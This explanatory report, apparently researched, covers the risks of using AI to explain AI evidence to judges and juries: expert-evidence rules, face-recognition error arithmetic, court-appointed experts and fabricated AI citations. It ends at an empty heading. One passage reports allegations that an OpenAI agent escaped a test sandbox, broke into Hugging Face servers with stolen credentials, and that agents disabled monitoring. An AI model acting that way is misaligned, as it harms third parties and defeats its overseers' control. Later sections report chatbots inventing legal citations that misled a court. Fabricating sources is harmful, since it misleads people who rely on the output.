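# The Risks of Using AI to Explain AI Evidence to Judges and Juries

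## What is AI evidence, and why does a court need it explained?

AI evidence is the output of an artificial intelligence system that a party offers as proof in court, or proof of how such a system behaved. Examples include a face-recognition match and, when a lawsuit turns on what an AI agent did, the activity logs of that agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. Few judges or jurors can understand such material without help, and for most of the history of technical evidence, human experts have explained it to them. AI systems now do some of that explaining by drafting expert reports, summarising evidence for judges and describing how other AI systems work. The danger is that an explanation can be clear and fluent but wrong, and the factfinder (the jury, or the judge where there is no jury) has little means of noticing.

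### Three ways AI enters a case

A party often offers an AI system's output as proof of something in the outside world. A face-recognition system compares a picture of an unknown person with stored pictures of known people and reports who looks most similar. DNA-mixture software analyzes a sample containing several people's DNA and estimates how strongly it points to one of them. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the scientific evidence manual for US federal judges, stress that such output is a prediction. A face-recognition algorithm estimates which photographs might show the right person, but it does not confirm a match the way a chemical test confirms the presence of a compound.

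A court has a different task when the dispute is about an AI system's own conduct. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that in July an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored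 signs of the agents' escape in the weeks before the attack, and that company officials told the state of more than 80 losses of control during testing. OpenAI says that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and that it has published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one.

OpenAI itself announced the break-in, so the harder questions are what the agents did beforehand, what the company could have foreseen and whether its safeguards were reasonable. Much of the evidence needed to answer them is in technical records.

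AI can also reach the courtroom inside a human expert's opinion. A radiologist might testify in a malpractice case after consulting an AI screening tool, and the jury would hear only from the radiologist. Federal civil procedure requires an expert's written report to disclose the facts or data the expert considered. Baker and Hobart expect parties to fight over whether this covers the tool's training data. An AI specialist could well argue that it must, because without that data nobody can tell whether the tool learned to detect the disease in question, or whether it learned from patients comparable to the one in the case.

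A single lawsuit can combine all of these. If a hospital's AI tool misses a tumour, its negative reading is evidence, its performance is in dispute, and the experts on either side may use AI to prepare their opinions.

### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

In a jury trial, the judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for the jury to hear, a task known as gatekeeping. The jury then decides how far to believe the evidence it hears, which lawyers call the weight of the evidence. When there is no jury, the judge does both.

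*Rule 702* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in the U.S. Code (2023), sets the gatekeeping standard for expert witnesses in US federal courts. The party calling a qualified expert must show the judge that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the factfinder, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The phrase "more likely than not" entered the rule in December 2023. Many courts had been leaving it to the jury to weigh a thin factual basis or a badly applied method, and the rules committee called those rulings incorrect. Concerns about forensic science were part of the reason for the amendment. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an insider's account of the drafting, describes how a report by presidential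 science advisers made the case for new safeguards on forensic testimony.

Federal courts draw on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, to judge reliability. Its non-exhaustive list of factors includes whether the technique can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and its general acceptance among scientists. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to assess reliability to all experts, including those who rely on technical skill or experience.

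Some states still use an older, simpler test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). Under this test, the method behind an expert's conclusion must have "gained general acceptance" in its field, as quoted in LSU Law's *The Frye Rule*. State courts apply their own evidence law, so the federal rule will not govern California's suit against OpenAI.

Both tests are hard to apply when the technique is an AI system. Dellefave, a litigator who summarised the judges' manual for other practitioners in 2026, points out that a court must first decide whether it is testing the sensors, the algorithm, the training data or the system as a whole. Error rates from a laboratory may not hold for the local population. General acceptance is also hard to establish, because engineers can accept face recognition as a field while doubting a particular product. Baker and Hobart therefore expect courts to examine each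 application in each context, with no single precedent settling the matter as precedents did for DNA analysis. Rule 702 governs witnesses, which leaves a gap when a party offers machine output without an expert. The federal rules committee chose to draft a Rule 707 for such output, as Runyon (2025) reports in *AI evidence in jury trials*.

Jurors still need evidence explained to them after a judge has admitted it. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Code, excluding expert testimony is the exception. A party only has to show that its expert's opinion is reliable, not that it is correct, and cross-examination and contrary evidence are supposed to expose weak evidence. But according to the same notes, jurors may lack the knowledge to evaluate an expert's methods or to see when a conclusion goes further than the methods allow. A judge therefore needs an explanation of how the AI system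 works and how well it has performed in tests, while a juror needs to know how much the particular output proves.

### From the explained system to the factfinder

When AI is used to explain AI evidence, the explained system is the one whose output or behaviour is at issue. The explainer, which is another AI system or sometimes the same one, describes, summarises or interprets that evidence. The factfinder receives the result, often through a human expert or a lawyer who has used the explainer.

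The AI system being explained may produce a false output, or a correct one for an irrelevant reason. Baker and Hobart imagine a search for a bank robber in which the algorithm selects a face because of a similar backdrop or the pattern on the robber's mask, and the user never learns why. Developers also update their products, so the version an expert examines before trial may differ from the one that produced the evidence. When conduct is in dispute, the records may be incomplete. Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An explainer working from logs with missing alerts could summarise every line accurately and still give a false picture of events.

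Using an AI to explain the evidence adds further risks. The explainer may have no access to the inner workings of the system it is explaining, and may guess at them instead. It may leave out an important qualification. It can also mislead through framing, which means using wording, order or emphasis that shifts judgment without stating anything false.

The factfinder may trust AI evidence too much. Baker and Hobart warn that jurors may assume it has the backing of science and so give it undue weight. At a panel that Runyon describes, Jawwaad Johnson of the National Center for State Courts similarly said that people often treat AI output as factual. Accepting an AI output that is wrong is called overreliance. A related hazard is false understanding, in which jurors feel confident that they have grasped the evidence but could not answer questions about it or spot its errors. Maura Grossman,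 a researcher and lawyer on the same panel, worried instead that heavy warnings would make jurors cynical about genuine evidence as well. These concerns rest on the judgment of experienced people rather than on measurements of how jurors behave.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of an AI system's output is faithful if it correctly states what caused that output, and plausible if it sounds right to its audience, whether or not it is faithful. Many explanations are both, so the difference is easy to overlook.

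Baker and Hobart retell a medical case in which an algorithm was accurate partly for the wrong reasons. Computer scientists at Stanford built an algorithm that diagnosed tuberculosis from chest X-rays better than doctors did. Outside researchers then found that it sometimes used information at the edge of the image, which revealed the type of X-ray machine. The algorithm raised its score for disease when the X-ray came from a portable machine. Portable machines are common in hospital rooms, and hospital patients are more likely to have pneumonia than people who can walk into a doctor's office. The machine type therefore helped predict disease, but it didn't show whether a patient's lungs were diseased.

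Suppose a lawyer asks why the system flagged one of these patients. "It found shadows typical of tuberculosis" is a plausible answer, and a doctor might give the same one. If the system flagged the patient because of the machine type, the faithful answer is "the picture came from a portable machine". The system's good record would not help a jury choose between these answers, because the shortcut contributed to that record. The choice matters a great deal to the patient's case because, in a hospital that used portable machines for everyone, the shortcut would raise every patient's score without distinguishing between them. A jury that had heard only about shadows would have no reason to ask about the equipment.

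A faithful explanation does not make the output correct. Often it is how people discover that the output was wrong.

### One million photographs

Face recognition also shows how a correct number can mislead. Suppose a system compares an image of a culprit with a gallery of one million photographs, each of a different person. Its false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that it wrongly reports as a match, is 1 in 10,000. That rate is small, but over a million comparisons it produces about 100 matches to innocent people. If the culprit is also in the gallery and matches, there are about 101 matches. Before anyone considers other evidence, the chance that a given match is the culprit is about 1 in 101.

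We can get the same result using odds. Before the search, the odds that any particular person in the gallery is the culprit are 1 to 999,999. Assuming the system matches the culprit, a match is 10,000 times as likely for the culprit as for an innocent person, so it multiplies those odds by 10,000, to about 1 to 100. Although the match greatly raises the odds of guilt, the person found is still about 99% likely to be innocent on this evidence alone.

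A juror who hears "1 in 10,000" may well take it for the chance that the defendant is innocent. Statisticians call this the prosecutor's fallacy. The figure is the chance that an innocent person would match, and turning it into the chance that a matching person is innocent requires the size of the gallery and whatever else is known about the case. Small changes in those facts move the answer a long way:

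| Situation | Innocent matches expected | Chance that a given match is the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| One million photographs, false match rate of 1 in 10,000, culprit in the gallery | 100 | about 1 in 101 |
| The same search, with only an even chance that the culprit is in the gallery | 100 | about 1 in 200 |
| Other evidence has already narrowed the field to 1,000 people, including the culprit | 0.1 | about 10 in 11 |
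| One million photographs, false match rate of 5 in 10 million, culprit in the gallery | 0.5 | about 2 in 3 |

The last row is closer to current technology. Slides by Grother for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) list algorithms from 2024 and 2025 that report a strong match at false match rates below 5 in 10 million. The rate of 1 in 10,000 keeps the arithmetic simple but does not describe the best products. Even at the lower rate, a match alone would leave about a one in three chance of accusing the wrong person.

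The multiplication has limits that a lay reader could not guess. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate and N is the number of people in the gallery. In the example, a false match is almost certain. But the formula holds only for systems that treat a search as N separate comparisons, as most do. A significant minority do not, and some of those keep their false positives steady as the gallery grows, so only tests of the search system itself can give the right figure.

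False match rates also differ between demographic groups, and NIST considers a case where false matches occur only within a group. Everyone wrongly matched would then fit the culprit's broad description. A witness who remembered "a young man" would add almost no support for the match, though a jury might treat that memory as independent confirmation. Jurors who compare the two photographs could make a similar mistake, because the system selected the defendant for looking like the culprit.

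The culprit may also be missing from the gallery, the set of photographs being searched. A search always produces a top-ranked face, and if the right person is absent, that face must be the wrong one. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) connects this problem with false arrests and proposes checking how other photographs of the top-ranked person rank. If those also rank near the top, the match is probably genuine, whereas a low rank suggests that the first photograph matched by accident, perhaps because of a similar beard, expression or lighting. In one test on good-quality images of white women, when a second photograph ranked second, there was about an 85% probability that the person sought was in the gallery. That test ran every search once with the person in the gallery and once without, so the starting odds were even. An investigator often doesn't know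 the starting odds, so a court cannot simply apply the 85% figure to a case.

The same confusion can arise with real figures. Baker and Hobart cite an 86% match rate for the FBI's system when it returns at least fifty possible matches. If it returns fifty different people, at most one is the person sought, and the average candidate's chance is below 2%. An explainer could give a jury very different impressions with two true statements, that the system has an 86% match rate or that at least 49 of the 50 people listed are the wrong person.

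### The case for AI help

This arithmetic is simple, but somebody has to raise it. Experts are expensive, and the poorer party often has none. If the prosecution's witness says "1 in 10,000" and the defence has nobody who knows to ask about the gallery, the jury may never learn that about 100 innocent people would match. The panel that Runyon describes suggested that courts may need to appoint specialists when parties can't afford their own. Judge Erica Yew of Santa Clara County, California, noted that courts already keep experts on call for hearings on a defendant's mental competence.

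Without an AI explainer, a party that has no expert may get only the opponent's explanation, or none. A chatbot that has the false match rate and the gallery size can work through the example in seconds, as often as the user asks. It can also help a lawyer prepare questions. Baker and Hobart write that judges need to know good questions to ask, though they do not need to be coders. An AI assistant could easily suggest the questions they propose: what the developer designed the system to do, how often it errs, and whether it performs as well in real use as in the laboratory. A ban on such help would most hurt people who cannot afford a human expert.

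This help is most reliable when the user can check it, as with a multiplication or a list of questions for a witness. An explainer cannot tell from a match report whether the culprit was in the gallery, whether the published error rate holds for a blurred image taken at night, or which part of the picture produced the score. It may answer these questions anyway, and a defendant with no expert would have trouble distinguishing the unsupported answers from the correct arithmetic in the same explanation.

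## Who can explain AI evidence besides the parties' own experts?

A judge who gets only one side's explanation of an AI system, or two explanations that contradict each other, can bring in a neutral specialist. US federal courts have three such roles. A court-appointed expert is a witness whom the judge chooses and both sides can question. A technical advisor teaches the judge in private and gives no evidence. A special master does part of the judge's own work, such as supervising the exchange of documents before trial or proposing findings. Judges developed these roles in disputes over medicine, accounts and patents, and they have begun to try special masters in lawsuits about AI.

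The Supreme Court held in 1920 that courts have an inherent power to appoint outsiders to help with particular duties. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 now governs court-appointed experts, and Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53 governs special masters. Courts still appoint technical advisors under their inherent power alone. *Counsel Courts Keep* (Hartman and Krevans, 2013) compares how all three work in patent cases, where judges regularly face technology they have never studied.

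| | Court-appointed expert | Technical advisor | Special master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | The judge | The judge, after hearing the parties |
| Who pays? | The parties in most civil cases, in shares the judge sets; public funds in criminal cases | No rule makes the parties pay | The parties, as the judge directs |
| Do the parties see the advice? | Yes, the expert must tell them any findings | Often not, unless the judge keeps a record and discloses it | They receive the master's orders and reports, but the judge may also allow private talks |
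| Can the parties question the person? | Yes, before trial and in court | No | Not as a witness, though they can object to the findings |
| Does the jury hear the person? | Yes, if the judge or a party calls the expert | No | Ordinarily not |

The chance to question the neutral expert is especially important for AI evidence, because an explanation of an AI system can contain a mistake that neither judge nor jury would notice, such as an error rate measured on an older version of the software. An expert working for the side that the mistake hurts is the person most likely to notice it, but can't correct advice that only the judge has heard.

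### An expert whom both sides can question

Under Rule 706, the judge first gives the parties a chance to argue against appointing an expert and may invite them to nominate candidates. The judge then sets out the expert's duties, in writing or in front of the parties. The expert must report any findings to both sides, who can question the expert under oath before trial. At trial, the judge or either party can call the expert to testify, and any party may cross-examine the expert, including the party that called them.

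In the face-recognition example, a court-appointed expert could test the system on images as poor as the one in the case. The expert could also explain to the jury why a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 does not mean there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the defendant is innocent. The defence could ask which version of the software the expert tested, and the prosecution could ask whether the test images were a fair comparison.

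In *United States v. Microsoft* (1998), the trial judge referred a dispute over Microsoft's licensing of Internet Explorer to a special master. The government defended the referral partly by citing the software's complexity, but an appeals court cancelled it. According to Hartman and Krevans, the appeals court considered a court-appointed expert under Rule 706 a much better source of technical help, because both sides could cross-examine the expert.

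The weak point of court-appointed experts is how judges choose them. In every case, experienced litigators check their own experts' background, biases and ability to explain things, but judges rarely appoint experts and may not have time for these checks. Hartman and Krevans fear that a law clerk will simply telephone an engineering professor at the local university. The risk of a poor fit is probably greater with AI, since someone who has spent a career on image recognition may never have read an AI agent's activity logs.

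### Advice that only the judge hears

*Reilly v. United States* (1988), the leading case on technical advisors, was a malpractice suit over a birth at a naval hospital that left a baby, Heather Reilly, with severe brain damage. The judge, who was sitting without a jury, had to estimate what she would have earned over a lifetime. He made phone calls to find an economist to help him and did not tell the lawyers. According to his own account in *Reilly*, he told one candidate, Dr. Feldman of Brown University, only that the case concerned an infant injured at birth and her lost earning capacity. Feldman asked whether the infant was Heather Reilly. He had already discussed the case with the family's lawyer, and he disqualified himself.

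The government found out when one of its lawyers happened to call Feldman too. It did not object at the time or ask for the advice in writing. The judge engaged another economist, met him twice briefly, and awarded about $11 million, including $1.1 million for lost earnings.

On appeal, the government argued that the trial judge should have followed Rule 706. Judge Selya, writing for the appeals court, rejected this argument because the rule applies to expert witnesses, and an advisor is not a witness. The court described the advisor as a sounding board who helps the judge learn a field's jargon and theory and think through the technical problems. An advisor may not supply evidence or look for facts outside the case record. The court also called appointing an advisor a "near-to-last resort" for cases of unusual difficulty.

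These limits are hard to enforce when nobody but the judge knows what the advisor said. In *Association of Mexican-American Educators v. California* (2000), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard a challenge to a test that California required of its teachers. The trial judge had appointed Stephen Klein, a specialist in whether tests measure what they are meant to measure. Klein reviewed the experts' evidence, heard their testimony and spoke privately with the judge. The plaintiffs objected that he had worked closely with one of the defendants and with a leading defence expert. The judge said they would be able to question him fully, but never called him as a witness.

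The majority upheld the judgment, finding no sign of impropriety and assuming that the judge had done his job properly. Judge Tashima dissented because the record did not show what influence Klein had. An appeals court could not tell whether Klein had used his own knowledge to discount a witness's opinion, relied on research that neither side had put in evidence, or only checked the judge's draft findings for technical slips.

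The trial court had compared Klein to a law clerk, whose conversations with a judge are confidential. Tashima thought the comparison failed because judges are experts in law and can recognise a clerk's bad legal research. They appoint technical advisors to help with subjects they don't know well, so they have little chance of recognising bad technical advice.

Tashima proposed five minimum safeguards. The judge should use a fair and open procedure to choose a neutral advisor, address any allegation that the advisor is biased or unqualified, and define the advisor's duties. The judge should also tell the advisor not to rely on information outside the record, and should disclose the advice through a report or a record of the conversations. Two years later the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, used these safeguards as guidelines in *TechSearch v. Intel* (2002). Hartman and Krevans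 report that the Ninth Circuit itself adopted them in 2004.

*TechSearch* also showed that problems can arise even when most of the safeguards are in place. The case concerned whether Intel's microprocessors infringed a patent on a way of making one chip run instructions written for another. The trial judge appointed a technical advisor, Dr. Hearn, who agreed not to investigate the case independently and was supposed to swear at the end that he had complied. He never filed that statement. He also bought computer equipment and software and billed for "research", which led TechSearch to suspect he had run experiments. The Federal Circuit found the evidence of experiments unconvincing and upheld the appointment. Judge Dyk agreed with the result but thought the advisor might have influenced the trial judge's analysis too heavily. In a footnote, the majority suggested that appeals courts might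 consider whether to allow technical advisors at all when the judge is also the factfinder.

*TechSearch* nevertheless makes a good argument for advisors, reasoning that judges cannot do their gatekeeping properly without the means to understand technical evidence. Justice Stephen Breyer had made a similar point in *General Electric v. Joiner*, a 1997 Supreme Court decision on how appeals courts should review a judge's gatekeeping. In a passage quoted by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, Breyer observed that judges were finding more ways to cope with scientific evidence, such as using pretrial conferences to narrow the scientific issues and holding hearings at which they examined the proposed experts themselves. He also endorsed appointing special masters and specially trained law clerks.

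The strength of this argument depends on what the judge asks. If the judge asks what a false match rate is, a private answer does little harm, because the parties' experts would give the same answer and any textbook can confirm it. But if the judge asks whether the rate in the manufacturer's report applies to a blurred night-time photograph, the advisor is settling a disputed question that the parties should be able to argue about. A conversation can easily move from the first kind of question to the second.

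Under the Civil Procedure Rules, English civil courts may appoint an assessor, someone with skill and experience in the subject, to help the judge. The role falls between an advisor and a witness. The parties learn the assessor's name and qualifications in advance and can object. If the assessor writes a report, the parties receive a copy but cannot cross-examine the assessor. Assessors are best known from shipping cases, where experienced mariners advise on seamanship. In *The Bow Spring* (2004), a dispute over a collision between two ships, the Court of Appeal held that the parties should have a chance to comment on the assessors' advice before the judge relies on it. A US judge could easily borrow this practice for a technical advisor on AI. Each side's expert could then point out mistakes in the advice, though only in writing or through a lawyer's argument. The model suits jury trials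 less well, because juries are rare in English civil cases and assessors advise the judge.

### Special masters in AI lawsuits

Rule 53 lets a judge appoint a special master for any duty the parties agree to. Without their agreement, a master can handle matters before and after trial that no available judge can deal with effectively and in time. A master can also hold trial proceedings on issues that no jury will decide, but only for a difficult calculation of damages or when some exceptional condition justifies it. Complexity alone doesn't count as exceptional. In 1957 the Supreme Court refused to let a judge refer complicated antitrust cases to a master for trial, because it saw difficult issues as a reason to have an experienced judge.

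The best-known appointment in an AI case came in December 2024, when a federal judge in New York appointed a special master to handle document disputes in a music-industry copyright suit. According to *Special Master Appointed In Music Industry AI Copyright Suit* (Mealey's, 2024), the judge said that disputes over electronically stored information needed more attention than the court could give them. In a California suit against Google, copyright holders complained that the company's disclosures lacked metadata they needed to identify protected works. Google said it had done more than the rules required. In September 2025 the judge declined to appoint a special master but agreed to hold a hearing on the complaint herself, according to *No Special Master, But Judge Will Hear AI Metadata Discovery Issue* (Mealey's, 2025).

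In both cases the job was to manage disclosure, not to explain how a model works. When a master makes a company hand over its training records, the parties' experts can analyse them, but the jury still needs a witness to explain what they mean. Disclosure still matters because an expert who never sees the logs or the training data has to guess, and the output of any AI system the expert uses is guesswork too.

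Cindy Chang, in a note for a New York University law journal, proposes a larger role for special masters in class actions by authors and artists who sue AI developers for copying their work. Before such a case can go ahead as a class action, the judge must decide whether the class members' claims have enough in common, and that may depend on which works the developer used and how they affected the model. Chang argues that judges cannot be expected to understand the inner workings of systems that even their developers do not fully understand. She would have judges appoint technical experts as special masters once a case reaches the exchange of evidence before class certification. The masters would advise on certification and on highly technical disputes over disclosure.

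Rule 53 leaves room for much of Chang's proposal, because the work comes before trial. But Chang also wants masters to examine threshold questions of liability, injury and causation. Hartman and Krevans note that in *Stauble v. Warrob* (1992), an appeals court held that a court cannot make an unwilling party submit a fundamental issue of liability to a master. Whether a model copied someone's work is close to being such an issue.

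Masters' usual backgrounds are another obstacle. Hartman and Krevans draw on a 2009 study of patent cases by Jay Kesan and Gwendolyn Ball for the Federal Judicial Center, which found that masters were typically lawyers and that their technical training often stopped at a bachelor's degree. The study's evidence on results is mixed. Among patent cases that lasted at least 1,000 days, appeals courts reversed 3.6% of those with a master and 11.7% of those without, but only eight appeals involved a master, and the difference vanished when the researchers included shorter cases. Cases with masters also lasted nearly three times as long on average, perhaps because judges appoint masters in the hardest cases. These findings give little reason to expect that a master would explain an AI system better than an expert witness could.

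### How often judges appoint experts

Many more judges see value in court-appointed experts than have ever appointed one. For *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging (1993) sent a questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 of them, or 20%, had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and about half of those had done so just once. *Court-Appointed Experts* estimates the total at roughly 225 appointments. Yet 87% of the judges who answered the question thought such experts were likely to be helpful in at least some types of case.

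Cecil and Willging then interviewed 68 of the judges who had made appointments. The judges considered an appointment an extraordinary step, to be taken only in the rare cases where the parties' own presentations left the court unable to assess the facts. Parties hardly ever suggested one, and courts often noticed the need just before trial, when it was too late to find someone. Paying the expert was also an obstacle, especially when one party was poor. Rule 706 therefore offers limited help to a civil litigant who cannot afford an expert, because the parties normally have to pay for the neutral one too.

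The survey went out in 1988, so its percentages don't show how often judges appoint experts today. The obstacles it found come mostly from the way litigation works, and AI evidence is unlikely to remove them. AI evidence could make the timing worse, because a party may not learn that an opposing expert relied on an AI tool until that expert's report arrives.

Judges in the survey who needed an expert had little trouble finding one, largely because they asked people they knew. That worked for finding doctors and accountants. But in a dispute about a leading AI company's newest model, many of the people who understand the model best will work for the company, compete with it or have been paid by it. Tashima raised the same problem about narrow fields in general, where the experts may already be aligned with one of the parties.

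### Do jurors defer to a neutral expert?

Critics of Rule 706 have long worried that jurors would regard the court's expert as "anointed, not appointed", a phrase from a congressional hearing in 1973. If they did, that expert's mistake could decide a case. Experiments with mock jurors only partly support this fear.

Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991), in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, showed 686 registered voters a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial. Of the voters, 540 deliberated as jurors and 146 were alternates who did not. The researchers varied whether the expert discussed rape trauma syndrome or a polygraph test, appeared for one side or as a neutral expert, and gave one-sided or balanced testimony. A control group heard no expert. Jurors gave the neutral expert no more weight than the partisan one. But those who deliberated responded less to the content of the testimony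 when the expert was neutral.

Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, found more deference to the court's expert. Mock jurors heard a civil case about a car accident injury, with a medical expert on each side. In some versions, a third expert, appointed by the court, sided with either the plaintiff or the defendant. The jurors agreed with the court's expert in every condition except when that expert favoured a corporate defendant. Cooper and Hall interpret this as jurors taking a mental shortcut, relying on cues about who is speaking instead of working through the evidence.

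The studies' designs may explain some of the disagreement. In the car-accident study, the neutral expert broke a tie between two opposing experts, so a juror who could not follow the medical evidence had an obvious reason to side with the majority. The exception for corporations also matters for AI, because the defendant in a lawsuit over an AI system will often be a large company. Jurors might follow a neutral expert who criticises the company's model but resist one who defends it.

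A real patent trial, *Monolithic Power Systems v. O2 Micro*, suggests that a court-appointed expert has moderate influence on jurors. The judge told the jury that the expert was independent and that they should assess his opinion as they would any other witness's. According to *Use of court-appointed expert not abuse of discretion* (Filewrapper, 2009), the expert thought that one claim of the patent was infringed and that the rest were invalid for obviousness. The jury agreed with much of his opinion, but found two claims infringed and all the claims invalid. The Federal Circuit upheld the appointment, though it expressed some unease about telling a jury that an expert is neutral. Rule 706 lets the judge withhold that information.

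The judges whom Cecil and Willging interviewed, however, said that an appointed expert's report or testimony strongly affected the outcome. This need not contradict the experiments, because almost all of the engineering cases in their sample were tried by judges without a jury. None of this research involved AI evidence. The closest comparison is the polygraph, which is also a machine whose output somebody has to interpret. The finding on content is the troubling one for AI, because jurors who pay less attention to what a neutral expert says would be less likely to notice an overstated conclusion.

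### Teaching judges before a case begins

Judges can learn some of what they need to know about AI outside any lawsuit. The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center published in 2025, includes the chapter on AI by Baker and Hobart. The manual has an advantage over a private advisor because both parties can read exactly what the judge has read and argue that it is wrong or out of date.

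Baker and Hobart say that, besides asking about a system's design and error rate, judges should ask whether its output is authentic and relevant to the case, and whether the factfinder understands the system's strengths, limits and risks, such as bias. Judges should also ask whether any judicial decision was made by an algorithm, a human or both, and whether the record shows this clearly enough for an appeals court to review it.

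A manual can't answer a judge's questions about a particular product. The chapter acknowledges that the field will have changed by the time the guide is published, and that a court may need expert testimony about the specific system in a case. A judge who had read the whole chapter would know to ask whether a company's safeguards worked as intended, but would still need someone to explain what an OpenAI agent did on a particular day in July 2026.

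### When the neutral relies on AI

A neutral expert, advisor or master can now ask an AI system for help, or receive AI-written material without knowing it. The second has already happened to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge. A federal court in California had appointed him special master in an insurance dispute, mainly to decide which of its documents the insurer could keep confidential. The dispute was not about AI, but the plaintiff's lawyers sent him a brief that contained AI-written material.

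In his order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), Wilner explains that one lawyer had used AI tools to produce an outline. Colleagues at another firm put its contents into the brief without checking them or knowing where they came from. About nine of the 27 legal citations were wrong, at least two of the cited authorities did not exist, and several quotations were invented. Wilner could not find two of the authorities and emailed the lawyers. They removed those two and sent back a brief that still contained about half a dozen other errors. He learned that AI was involved only after he ordered them to explain themselves.

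Wilner wrote that the brief had "affirmatively misled" him. He had found its citations persuasive, or at least intriguing, and nearly included them in a judicial order. He noted that the invented authorities were close to the actual law, which made them more plausible. He rejected the plaintiff's briefs, refused the disclosure she had asked for and ordered the two law firms to pay $31,100.

Wilner caught the problem by looking up the decisions. He had spent his career in the law he was checking, and a database held the text of every real case. A judge may have no such way to check a technical advisor's claims about an AI system. Suppose an AI explainer reports that a hospital's screening tool flagged a patient because of a shadow in the left lung. The judge could not look up the true reason, and an advisor without access to the tool could not establish it either. *Lacey* is one incident,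 and it involved invented citations rather than a mistaken account of a machine, but it shows that even a neutral who knows the subject and can check the claims can come close to adopting an AI system's fabrication.

The consequences of using an AI explainer would differ between the three roles. A court-appointed expert who used one would have to answer questions about it, and a prepared lawyer could ask what the expert had verified independently. (The next section discusses how far such tools already shape experts' reports.) The parties receive a special master's findings and can object to them, and in most cases the judge must then consider the disputed findings afresh. Rule 53 also requires the appointment order to specify which materials the master must keep and file, so a judge could include any exchanges with an AI system.

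A technical advisor's use of AI could go unnoticed. Under the *TechSearch* guidelines, an advisor may not rely on information outside the record, apart from the advisor's own knowledge of the technology. A chatbot's answer is neither in the record nor part of what the advisor knows, so a strict reading would forbid relying on it. But the trial judge in that case had promised to identify the advisor's outside sources, except for material that a person versed in the field would reasonably be expected to rely on. As engineers come to use AI tools routinely, an advisor could argue that the tools fall within a similar exception. TechSearch became suspicious because it learned of Hearn's purchases and his bills. If an advisor already pays for a chatbot, there might be no new purchase or bill to reveal its use.

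Shared tools could also weaken the independence that makes a neutral useful. If the court's expert and one party's expert consult the same AI model, they may repeat the same mistake, and a jury would probably take their agreement as confirmation. Rule 53 requires a prospective master to disclose any grounds for disqualification, such as a financial interest in one of the parties, but it does not mention the master's software. In a suit against OpenAI, a neutral with no ties to the company could therefore use its own product, ChatGPT, to interpret the logs of an OpenAI agent.

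## What happens when expert witnesses let AI write the explanation?

The parties' own experts also use AI tools to draft reports, find references and check calculations, and since 2023 several courts have had to decide how to respond. In *Kohls v. Ellison* and *Concord v. Anthropic*, both from 2025, the witnesses were explaining something about AI to a judge. *Matter of Weber* (2024), about a house in the Bahamas, and the 2026 Watson Grinding trial, about a gas explosion, did not concern AI evidence. They are still relevant because a chatbot's work entered the case under an expert's name, and because that work was easier to check than an account of how an AI system behaves.

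### Invented references in a declaration about AI

Minnesota bans spreading certain deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to injure a political candidate or influence an election. Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson argued that the law violated free speech and asked a federal judge to block it while their case continued. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, responded with declarations (sworn written statements) from two professors who explained AI, deepfakes and the danger to democracy. One was Jeff Hancock, who directs a social media laboratory at Stanford University.

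Hancock drafted his declaration with the help of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. According to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), he put the word "cite" in brackets in his prompts as a reminder to add sources later, and did not notice when GPT-4o inserted invented sources instead. He had intended to cite his own article in one of those places. The finished declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. The plaintiffs moved to exclude his evidence, alleging that he had included fabricated material. When Ellison's office contacted him, Hancock admitted the errors but stood by the points he had made.

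Judge Laura Provinzino refused to consider any of Hancock's declaration. Because the rules of evidence are looser at this early stage, she looked at his competence, personal knowledge and credibility instead of applying the full Rule 702 test. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude* (2025), she wrote that citing fake sources under penalty of perjury "shatters his credibility with this Court", even if the mistake was innocent and his points were true. She was troubled that Hancock normally used software to check references for academic articles but had not done so for a court. She did not object to experts using AI for research, but she suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results.

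Provinzino was deciding whether she could trust the witness, and did not decide whether his account of deepfakes was right. She still had an explanation to work with because she accepted the other professor's declaration. Ellison still prevailed on the motion three days later, when the court declined to block the law because the only plaintiff with standing to sue lacked the harm that an injunction requires, according to Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert Over AI Fabrications, Denies Injunction Of Deepfake Law* (2025).

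### A Claude error in evidence about Claude

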